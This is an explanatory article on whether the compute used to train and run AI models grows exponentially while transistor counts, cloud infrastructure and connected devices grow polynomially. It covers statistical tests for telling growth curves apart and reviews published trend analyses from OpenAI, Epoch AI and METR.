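# Does AI compute demand grow exponentially while other computing resources grow polynomially?

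## What does the claim say, and which quantities does it compare?

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which people who build or study AI call *compute*. Over the past decade, the compute used for the largest models has grown much faster than most things the computer industry counts. Writers on AI often illustrate this by comparing compute with an older measure: the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip, the data centres that rent out computing over the internet ("the cloud"), or the number of devices on the internet.

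In its strict form, the claim is that the compute used to train and run AI models grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year, while cloud infrastructure, connected devices and transistor counts grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of the time elapsed. This claim about the shapes of the curves is stronger than saying that AI compute grows faster. An exponential curve eventually overtakes every polynomial, so if the claim is right, the other quantities cannot keep up unless their growth stops being polynomial. If they also grow exponentially but more slowly, the gap depends on the growth rates, which can change.

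The strict form of the claim is a more precise version of a common comparison, and no well-known work has it as its thesis. Most people who make that comparison never use the word "polynomial", and many would probably reject it.

### What compute is, and how people count it

The word has two senses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, compute means the equipment: specialised chips, with the data centres and electricity that run them. The claim needs the arithmetical sense, in which compute is the number of operations a computer performs, or its capacity to perform them. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single sum such as one multiplication. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, pictures a room of office workers with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. (Mustafa Suleyman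 co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now works on AI at Microsoft.)

FLOP/s measures speed as the number of operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry now compares others against, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15, by Suleyman's figures.

Training is the process by which a model learns to recognise patterns in large datasets, and inference is the use of the finished model on new data; both definitions follow USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission wrote for Congress. Training compute is the total for producing one model. Suleyman puts it at over 10^26 FLOP for the largest models of 2025. A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years for that, and 100,000 of them would need twelve days. (Real runs take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

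Inference compute accumulates as people use a model. In *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) give the example of Gemini Ultra, a large Google model. They assume that a medium-length exchange uses about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. If 100 million people each had one such exchange a day, they would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, as much as training the model took.

Installed capacity is the number of operations per second that all chips in service, whether in one data centre or worldwide, could perform at a given time. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026). That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) estimates this kind of capacity by multiplying each year's spending on computing by the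 FLOP/s a dollar buys, adding up the years, and subtracting depreciation.

The growth pattern of a series depends on whether it counts the stock or the yearly additions. Suppose a factory sells 100 chips every year and none wears out. Sales are flat, but the stock grows linearly, from 100 to 200 to 300. If sales rose by 100 chips a year, the stock would grow roughly as the square of time. Switching from sales to stock can therefore raise the degree of a polynomial, but it can't turn a polynomial into an exponential.

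### Demand, use and supply

People usually state the claim in terms of AI compute *demand*, which is its least precise term. Demand is the amount of compute buyers would use at a given price, use is the amount they actually use, and supply is the amount available. Suppose buyers would use 20 million chip-hours a day at $2 an hour, but only 10 million are available. Recorded use is then 10 million. If the number of chips doubles next year, use can double even if demand at that price stays the same.

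Demand for AI computing currently exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, and that chips sit in warehouses where the grid cannot power them. Recorded use therefore understates demand by an unknown amount. Azhar and colleagues modelled demand separately from supply and expected generative AI to need only about 34% of the world's AI data-centre computing by 2028. The shortages of 2026 suggest that estimate was too low, though it left out training and assumed ample electricity.

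Most writers who say "demand" measure use. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) defines computing demand as the total number of processor cycles executed. A teaching calculator at Stanford defines it as the operations consumed in AI training and inference, and sets growth at 310% a year for demand, 45% for chip production and 15% for energy. Use can't outgrow chip capacity like this for long, because every operation has to run on a chip. The calculator's makers call it a "pedagogical toy". Its chip figure is also far below Epoch AI's current one, in which the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold (150%) a year.

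So the series that could test the claim record use or supply, and they do not share a unit.

| Series | Usual unit | What the number records |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP per model | Use |
| Inference compute | FLOP per year | Use |
| AI chip sales | FLOP/s added per quarter | Supply |
| Transistor count | Transistors per chip | Supply, as a property of one product |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data centres, megawatts or dollars | Supply, or spending |
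| Connected devices | Devices in service | Use |

The first and fourth rows are the hardest to compare. Training compute is the total work done by many thousands of chips over weeks or months, while a transistor count describes a single chip. A company can also increase its training compute by buying more chips.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number, its annual growth factor g, every year. After t years it has grown from N₀ to N(t) = N₀ × gᵗ. A constant growth factor gives a constant doubling time. The training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. At g = 1.05, the doubling time is about 14 years.

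Exponential growth can be slow. In *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025) project the number of connected devices as 25 billion × 1.05ᵗ, where t is the number of years after 2026. That gives about 41 billion devices in 2036. The growth is exponential because they assume a constant rate of 5% a year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) cites an even slower example from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who assumed that energy use grows by 1% a year. Over 3,200 years, that multiplies energy use about 67 trillion times.

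Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of elapsed time: N(t) = a × tᵏ, where a and k are constant. Linear growth has k = 1, quadratic growth k = 2, and cubic growth k = 3. Percentage growth shrinks as time passes, and is roughly k/t a year once t is large. A cubic series grows eightfold between its first year and its second, by 33% from year 10 to year 11, and by 6% from year 50 to year 51. By about year 61 its growth has slowed to 5%, and from then on an exponential series growing 5% a year has the higher growth rate. Even so, 1.05ᵗ takes about 360 years to overtake t³, so the distinction between exponential and polynomial growth may take a very long time to matter.

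Everyday usage blurs the distinction between exponential and polynomial growth. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* explains exponential growth as a number that "keeps going up faster", but quadratics and cubics do that too, because the amount added each year keeps rising. Suleyman makes the opposite mistake when he notes that the memory bandwidth of AI chips (how fast they can fetch data) grew about fourfold while their raw speed grew about eightfold, and calls the fourfold rise "not quite exponential". Total growth over a period can't show whether the growth was exponential. His own figures are 2 terabytes per second in 2020, 3.35 in 2022 and 8 in 2024, so the growth factor rose from one two-year period to the next. Three points prove little, but these don't show growth slower than exponential. He seems to mean that bandwidth grew more slowly than raw speed.

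### Three readings

Even if AI compute has grown faster than other computing resources, there are three ways to read the curves. The strict claim is that they differ in kind, with AI compute demand growing exponentially and other resources growing polynomially. Alternatively, they could all be exponentials with different growth rates, or all S-curves at different stages.

The closest published statement of a contrast between exponential and polynomial growth is a line from the investor research site MacroMicro, which describes exponential digital growth running into the "linear growth limits of the physical world". Linear growth is polynomial, so the line fits the claim, but it concerns electricity and industrial supply chains, not transistor counts or devices. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that demand for computation grows exponentially while bottlenecks in chipmaking hold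 data centres back, but growth slowed by constraints need not be polynomial. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) made an early version of the comparison, between exponentially growing data and processors that would need two decades to double in performance. Doubling in twenty years is growth of 3.5% a year, which would also be exponential if that rate held.

A much more common view is that AI compute demand and other computing resources both grow exponentially, but at different rates. The consulting firm Bain (2025) writes in its technology report that AI's compute demand is growing at more than twice the rate of Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By demand, Bain means the computations needed to support the models. Moore's law is itself exponential, so Bain's comparison doesn't support the strict claim that other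 resources grow polynomially. The comparison is also vague about the size of the difference. If "twice the rate" means half the doubling time, AI compute would double every year, whereas Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months gives between four and five doublings every two years. Bain's forecast also measures electrical power instead of computations, reaching 200 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Chips do more work per watt with each generation, so power and computations grow at different rates.

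Other comparisons have the same form. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports that frontier training compute doubles roughly four times faster than transistor counts did during their long boom, and adds that transistor count is a much narrower property. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives a doubling time of six months, or a sixteenfold rise every two years compared with the twofold rise of Moore's law, and attributes the difference to investment that tripled every year. Our World in Data presents transistor growth as exponential and plots the counts on a logarithmic axis, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. This evidence alone does not rule out polynomial growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, estimated doubling times by fitting exponential curves to each AI indicator, and such a fit gives a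 doubling time even if the true growth is not exponential.

On the S-curve reading, every series follows something like a logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is N(t) = K / (1 + c × e⁻ʳᵗ), where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and c is a constant set by the starting level. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K), so a series at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine-tenths of its initial rate, which makes the early part easy to mistake for an exponential.

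Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, come closest to comparing the candidate curves directly. They fitted logistic curves to the average number of transistors in new graphics chips (1982 to 2022) and to the number of internet users (1992 to 2020), and projected that both would approach saturation after 2035. They fitted no curve to compute, and compared exponential and polynomial fits only for the cumulative number of famous AI systems. The exponential explained more of the variation overall (94.5% against 92.3%), but the polynomial explained more for systems from industry (82.3% against 73.3%). A sum of several logistic curves fitted much better than either.

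Fits to AI capabilities also don't establish how compute grows, because capability and compute can follow different curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues for an S-curve in what models can do. On Epoch AI's index, capability has lately risen by a steady 14 points a year, while training compute has grown fivefold each year.

Axios makes the general case for S-curves, that every real-world exponential eventually flattens. That is surely right, but it is little help in predicting the next ten years unless someone can say where the ceiling is, and a slowdown alone doesn't reveal that. Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that training compute could not keep growing for long at the rate researchers at the AI company OpenAI had measured in 2018, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Growth did slow, from a doubling about every 3.4 months in OpenAI's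 figures to one every 5.2 months since 2020 in Epoch AI's, but that is still fivefold growth a year, far from levelling off. Suleyman sees no sign of flattening.

The strict claim, that the curves differ in kind, and its most common rival, that they differ only in rate, lead to different predictions only for the slower series. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI training compute grows fivefold a year and that another series, now 20 years old, is growing by about 10% a year. Under either reading, AI compute multiplies by nearly 10 million over ten years. If the other series is quadratic, it multiplies by 2.25 in that time, and its growth slows to 7% a year by the end. If it is exponential, it multiplies by 2.65. Even after a decade of new data, the two predictions for the slower series would differ by less than a fifth.

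The S-curve reading differs from both in how AI compute itself grows. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's level, compute would still grow more than fourfold in the third year and look exponential. It would grow by about a quarter in the sixth year and would have nearly stopped growing by the eighth.

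## How can data show whether growth is exponential or polynomial?

An exponential and a polynomial of degree two or more both bend upwards on an ordinary chart, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. The proportional growth rate, which is the amount a series adds in a year divided by the amount already there, distinguishes them better.

### The growth-rate test

An exponential has the form N(t) = A × eʳᵗ, where A is the starting level and r is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. (Growth of 5% a year gives r = 0.049, and growth of 4.5 times a year gives r = 1.50.) At time t, the series is growing at a rate of r × A × eʳᵗ per year. Dividing that rate by N(t) gives r, so the relative growth rate is constant.

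The power curve N(t) = A × tᵏ grows by k × A × tᵏ⁻¹ per year. Dividing by N(t) gives a relative growth rate of k/t, which halves each time t doubles, whatever the value of k. The test is therefore to calculate the relative growth rate for each year and check whether it stays constant, as in exponential growth, or shrinks in proportion to 1/t, as in polynomial growth.

Two kinds of chart let people distinguish exponential from polynomial growth by eye. A log-linear chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. The exponential becomes log N = log A + rt, a straight line with slope r, while the power curve starts steep and flattens. A log-log chart has a logarithmic time axis as well. The power curve then becomes log N = log A + k log t, a straight line with slope k, and the exponential bends upwards.

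*The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* plotted the 2014 case counts of each district with at least 100 cases on a log-linear chart, and looked for straight stretches lasting at least three generations of infection, or about six weeks. *Predicting Subnational Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic Dynamics from Sociodemographic Indicators* found that the national totals grew approximately exponentially, but that a polynomial better described early growth in the districts. A total can grow faster than its typical part because new parts keep joining it. The same could happen with a worldwide count of devices, which adds up countries and product types that began growing at different dates.

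### A slow series and a fast one

A series that grows by exactly 5% a year for ten years ends at 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times its starting level. Halfway through, it is at 1.276 times that level, while a straight line between the same endpoints is at 1.314, a gap of only 3%. Most counts of servers or connected devices have larger errors than that.

Yearly growth rates don't help much. Along the straight line, growth slows from 6.3% in the first year to 4.0% in the last. But if each count has a random error of 3%, each yearly growth figure has an error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.3-point slowdown.

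A series that grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI found for training compute between 2010 and 2024, grows by a factor of 4.5¹⁴, or about 1.4 billion, from year 1 to year 15. For a power curve to have the same endpoints, 15ᵏ must equal 1.4 billion, so k is about 7.8. That curve grows more than 200-fold between year 1 and year 2, but only 1.7-fold between year 14 and year 15. In year 8 it is about 280 times as high as the exponential, a gap large enough to distinguish the two even if every estimate of compute were wrong by a factor of ten.

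In general, if a quantity grows as t^k, where t is the time since growth began, then t must multiply by F^(1/k) for the quantity to multiply by F. The quantity's proportional growth rate is k/t, so the rate falls by that same factor of F^(1/k).

| Growth observed | Total growth (F) | Fall in growth rate if linear | Fall if cubic | Fall if tenth-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for 10 years | 1.63-fold | 1.63-fold | 1.18-fold | 1.05-fold |
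| Doubling every 2 years for 20 years | 1,024-fold | 1,024-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| 4.5-fold a year for 14 years | 1.4 billion-fold | 1.4 billion-fold | 1,100-fold | 8-fold |

The test therefore depends on how many times the series has doubled, not how many years the record covers. A series that has doubled ten times at a steady rate can't be a cubic, because a cubic's growth rate would have fallen tenfold over those doublings. The slow series in the first row has not doubled once. If it were a cubic, its growth rate would have fallen only from 5.3% to 4.5% over the decade, and few statistics on computing are good enough to show that.

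### Year zero, high degrees and S-curves

Using the formula k/t requires choosing a date at which t = 0, and most technologies don't have an obvious one. If the number of connected devices is growing by 5% a year in 2026 and we count from 1969, when computers first exchanged messages over the ARPANET, t is 57 and k is about 2.9, so the growth looks almost cubic. If we count from 1991, when the World Wide Web opened to the public, k is about 1.8. The choice of starting date also affects whether the data form a straight line on a log-log chart.

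An earlier starting year can make a polynomial plausible even in the fast case. Counting from 1950, around when AI research began, 2010 becomes year 60 and 2024 becomes year 74. A power curve through the same endpoints needs a degree of about 100, but its annual growth factor falls only from 5.3 to 3.9, a decline that ordinary scatter in the data could hide.

One solution is to relate growth to the size of the series instead of its age. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) uses the equation C′ = r × Cᵖ, where C is the current total and C′ is the amount added per unit of time. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and linear when p = 0. Values in between give polynomials of degree 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.5 gives a quadratic and p = 0.9 a tenth-degree polynomial. Dividing by C gives a growth rate of r × Cᵖ⁻¹, which doesn't depend on the date. If this rate stays the same as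 C grows, growth is exponential.

Fitting the equation requires estimating p from the data, and short records leave that estimate very uncertain. Chowell and Viboud report values for the early phase of past epidemics from about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease in Uruguay to above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, all with substantial uncertainty.

A p close to 1 is also hard to interpret because polynomials of very high degree resemble exponentials. The expression (1 + rt/n)ⁿ is a polynomial of degree n, and it tends to eʳᵗ as n grows. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves* uses the same expression under the name "q-exponential", with n = 1/(1 − q). Its growth rate is r/(1 + rt/n), which falls to half its initial value after n/r years. That takes 66 years for a hundredth-degree polynomial that starts out growing 4.5-fold a year, and 61 years for a cubic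 that starts at 5% a year.

So no dataset can rule out polynomials of every degree. Someone who thinks growth is polynomial can always keep that view by raising the degree, but doing so makes the view much less informative. Nobody has a theory that predicts compute will grow as the hundredth power of time, and over any period people plan for, such a curve would be practically indistinguishable from an exponential. The claim that other computing resources grow polynomially is only interesting if the degree is low.

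A polynomial that initially looks exponential does eventually diverge from an exponential. Chowell and Viboud simulated 500 outbreaks with p = 0.96, equivalent to a polynomial of degree 25, and fitted an exponential to the first 15 days of each. Forecasts for the next 15 days soon became inaccurate. At the simulations' initial growth rate of 0.4 per day, a true exponential would be nine times as high as the degree-25 curve by day 30.

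Logistic curves pose a different problem because the growth rate may be constant now and fall later. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data contain much information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling. They construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited, error-free data could not show where the ceiling is.

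S-curves fitted to early data tend to place the midpoint too early, close to the present, and the ceiling too low, at about twice the current level. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, the estimated midpoint kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. They cite predictions of peak oil as a real example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many papers since then have predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising.

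There is a similar dispute over measurements of what AI models can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time, and fits an exponential to the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a logistic curve to 15 of the models and put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, within six months of the newest model in the data. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fitted midpoint to fall that close to the newest data whether or not growth was really slowing.

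A second model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built from two S-curves, gives much the same projections as the exponential until about July 2026. Later data should have shown which model fit better, but METR's plot ended in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. By then the newest AI models were near the limit of METR's test, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

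### Choosing between fitted curves

Researchers fit several curves to a series and compare them. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and noted that the field has no generally accepted best method. Still, most careful comparisons follow similar steps.

The first step is to fit every candidate curve to the same data on the same scale. A fit to the logarithms gives a 10% error the same weight at the start and end of the series. A fit to the raw numbers gives most of the weight to the last few points, because they are the largest. In the METR dispute, the logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison measured errors in the raw task lengths, which the logistic curve had been fitted to minimise, while METR's exponential had been fitted to minimise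 errors in the logarithms. The paper that made the comparison acknowledges that it is unfair.

The next step is to penalise curves for flexibility, since a curve with more adjustable constants will nearly always fit better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with the formula

BIC = j × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

where j is the number of fitted constants, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower is better. A difference of 10 points corresponds to odds of roughly 150 to 1, if both curves were equally plausible beforehand. An exponential has two constants (A and r), and so does a power curve with a fixed year zero (A and k). If the power curve may also choose its own year zero it has three, and with 50 data points the extra constant costs it 3.9 points.

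BIC can't settle the question when the data contain too little information. For the earlier series growing 5% a year, with 11 yearly counts that each have an independent random error of 3%, BIC favours the exponential over the best straight line by an average of only 1.3 points, or odds of about 2 to 1. After twenty years the exponential leads the straight line by roughly 30 points, which is decisive, but it leads a cubic by only about 4. These figures are also optimistic, because errors in real counts are rarely independent. For example, if a research firm changes its definition of a connected device, every later count shifts together.

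Cross-validation tests a curve on data that weren't used to fit it. The researcher splits the data into, for example, ten parts, fits the curve to nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Needlessly flexible curves do badly because they fit the noise. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, which models how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, a single flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs predicted held-out data better than a simple logistic regression. Earlier tests had found no such improvement from giving each AI its own flexible curve. Ordinary cross-validation is less suited to questions about growth, because most of the held-out points lie between points used to fit the curve. Holding out the most recent years is a harder and more relevant test.

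Bootstrapping shows how much the answer depends on which data points are in the sample. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so some points appear more than once and others not at all. Fitting the curves to a thousand such samples gives a range for the growth rate and the share of samples in which each curve fits best. Drawing points one by one ignores any correlation between neighbouring years, so the range can be too narrow for time series. These methods can disagree. Epoch AI used all three in its work on training compute, and in one case kept the simple exponential because cross-validation did not support the more complicated curve, which had the better BIC score.

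Many writers report only R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. R² is nearly useless for telling exponential from polynomial growth in a series that keeps rising. A straight line fitted to ten years of perfect 5% exponential growth has an R² of 0.995, even though it is the wrong curve. *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* found in simulations that R² rarely changed before the third or fourth decimal place even when the model was much worse, and that BIC did significantly better. METR's exponential fit has an R² of 0.98, but that does not rule out an S-curve. Jin and colleagues also relied on explained variation when they compared exponential and polynomial fits to the cumulative number of famous AI systems, which can never fall.

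In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed how badly trending data can mislead. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard test found a significant relationship between the two series about three-quarters of the time. They also cite a regression of British consumption on money supply and spending, with an R² of 0.99 after a correction for the number of variables. When the same regression used yearly changes instead of levels, the R² was −0.03. They recommend fitting both levels and changes, which suits this question because yearly changes in the logarithm of a series are its growth rates.

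### Testing a growth law on the past

Fitting a trend line assumes that the series returns to the line after every disturbance. Technologies may not behave like that. If a shortage holds back chip production for a year, the industry may carry on from the lower level without ever catching up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

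yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. Without the shocks, the cost would change exponentially at a constant rate. Each shock shifts all later values, so the series can move away from its old trend line and stay away even though μ has not changed.

They started with 66 technologies, dropped those without a statistically significant fall in cost, and tested the model on the remaining 53, which ranged from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and beer. For each technology, they picked a past date, estimated μ from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible date gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

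If the model is right, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, using m past changes, should be K² × (τ + τ²/m), where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from error in the estimated drift. With five past changes, a forecast typically misses by about 5.5K at ten years and 10K at twenty. With fifteen past changes, the typical ten-year error falls to about 4K.

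The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year. The model then also reproduced the spread of the errors. The cost of solar panels had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond forecast that the decline would probably continue, with a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

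Their results make a slowdown in a slowly growing series even harder to interpret. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, but even for one whose cost falls 5% a year, their fitted relationship gives a typical shock of about 6 percentage points. If a device count growing 5% a year were equally erratic, random shocks alone would typically change its average growth by nearly 4 points, up or down, from one five-year period to the next. Following the straight line from the earlier example would lower its average growth by only 1.2 points, from 5.5% a year in the first five years to 4.3% in the next five.

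This is some evidence that the costs of technologies in general change exponentially. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of history, as would happen if the rate of change were stable. However, they did not test polynomials as an alternative. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, which a polynomial trend would also produce, though few of their series were long enough to test this.

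Results about costs may not carry over to quantities. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. A constant growth rate is therefore a less safe assumption for data centres and connected devices, which are quantities, than for the price of a transistor.

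## Has the compute used to train AI models grown exponentially?

The best-known early measurement of this growth is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, from 2018. OpenAI chose 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. On this estimate, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year.

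OpenAI argued only that nobody should be confident this trend would stop in the short term, because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. The trend broke at about the time OpenAI published its analysis. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest runs had not doubled in almost three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but would have used about 550 times as much if the trend had continued. Extended to mid-2025, the trend gives a training run of about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, nearly 70,000 times the largest publicly known run.

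OpenAI's estimate described the years it covered fairly well but failed as a forecast. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Its data give a doubling time of 3.7 months for OpenAI's period, so the larger sample hardly changes the result, but including a longer period does.

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time (range) | Annual growth factor |
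|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3 |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI likewise estimated that it doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Growth sped up around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (training neural networks with many layers).

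The trend in the third row is less certain. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, companies began to train some systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest of the field used. Sevilla and colleagues treated these systems as a separate trend, but they chose them by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical threshold to justify the choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction, and that the slower growth of the large systems may be noise.

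### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI, which continued this work, repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 for the deep-learning period in the 2022 study. All 333 models are "notable", meaning they had more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, mattered historically, or had many users. Their training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

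Training compute for frontier models, defined as the ten largest at any time, grew faster, by a factor of 5.3 a year (4.9 to 5.7). Any cut-off between five and twenty models gives a factor between 5.2 and 5.4. Changing the type of definition has a larger effect. The 2022 study selected models that used far more compute than their contemporaries, and applying that rule to the 2024 data gives a factor of only 3.7 a year.

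Epoch AI then asked whether a single exponential was the right curve. It compared four candidates:

- a simple exponential, with one growth factor throughout;
- an exponential whose growth factor changes once, at a date the fit chooses;
- two separate exponentials with a jump between them;
- a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table gives each curve's BIC score (lower is better). Scores are comparable only within a column.

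| Curve | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier models without two AlphaGo systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1,351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 |
| Change of slope | 1,358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 |
| Jump | 1,361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 |
| Hyperbola | 1,354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 |

For notable models, the simple exponential fits best, but only by a small margin. The hyperbola scores less than 3 points worse, and when Epoch AI redrew the sample 1,000 times, a curve with a change of slope fit better than the simple exponential in 42% of the draws. It therefore remains possible that growth accelerated during the period.

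The evidence is clearer for frontier models. Without the two AlphaGo systems, a trend with a change of slope fits better than a simple exponential by 21 points, or odds of about 35,000 to 1, and it fit better in every redrawn sample. The true odds are probably less lopsided, because models from the same few companies are not independent observations. Growth slowed in early 2018, give or take a year and a half, and then continued at 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI suggests that growth was faster until about 2018 because researchers were using up a backlog of idle computing power, but it isn't confident of that explanation.

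The two systems are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because they spent most of their compute simulating games to generate their training data, and because they distort the trend. They used so much more compute than other systems of their time that growth looks faster before them and slower after them. With them included, the change-of-slope curve puts growth since 2018 at only 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI describes this as the best fit in its text, but in its table the curve with a jump scores 6 points better, and that curve gives growth of about 4.4-fold. Without the AlphaGo systems, the jump version gives 4.8-fold. Any figure from 3.3 to 4.8 is therefore defensible for the frontier between 2018 and 2024, and all four fits show slower growth than before.

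Training compute for language models grew faster at first because they started small and were catching up with the largest AI models. It grew 9.5-fold a year for notable language models between June 2017 and May 2024, but growth for the ten largest slowed to about 5.0-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3) after mid-2020, once they had reached the overall frontier. Compute for the largest models at individual companies grew at similar rates: 5.3-fold a year at OpenAI, 4.9 at Google DeepMind and 7.1 at Meta, all with wide margins of error.

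### Could a polynomial or an S-curve fit?

Epoch AI's four candidate curves are all exponential or faster, and it did not fit a polynomial or logistic curve. This omission matters because a power curve that bends gradually on a logarithmic chart would look much like two straight lines meeting at a kink. The 2018 slowdown might be such a bend.

A power curve's growth rate is k/t, so it halves each time the curve's age doubles. The published growth rates allow a rough test of whether compute follows this pattern. Frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, and 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024. In natural logarithms, the rate fell from 1.93 to 1.44, or by about a quarter, though the overlap between the periods slightly blurs the contrast.

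If the power curve starts in 2009, just before the deep-learning data begin, it needs a degree of about 8 to grow an average of 6.9-fold a year until mid-2020. Between 2018 and May 2024, that curve grows only about twofold a year, or 84-fold in total. The measured rate of 4.2-fold a year amounts to nearly 10,000-fold over the same period. Even the lowest estimate, 3.3-fold a year, amounts to about 2,000-fold, so the gap is too large for any plausible error in the data to explain.

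An earlier start date makes the predicted slowdown gentler, and a curve of about the 35th degree that starts in 1996 matches both growth rates. But that curve grows much too fast in earlier years. It would have been growing about 60-fold a year in 2005, when training compute was actually growing about 1.5-fold a year, according to data from Sevilla and colleagues. A power curve's percentage growth can only fall, whereas the growth rate of training compute rose sharply around 2010. A single power curve therefore slows down far too much if it starts near 2010, and grows far too fast before 2010 if it starts much earlier.

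A similar calculation rules out 2018 as the midpoint of an S-curve. When growth on a logistic curve has fallen a quarter below its initial rate, the series has reached a quarter of its ceiling. The later of the two periods centres on early 2021, so compute could have risen only about fourfold from its level then. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling remains possible, though it would not explain the slowdown.

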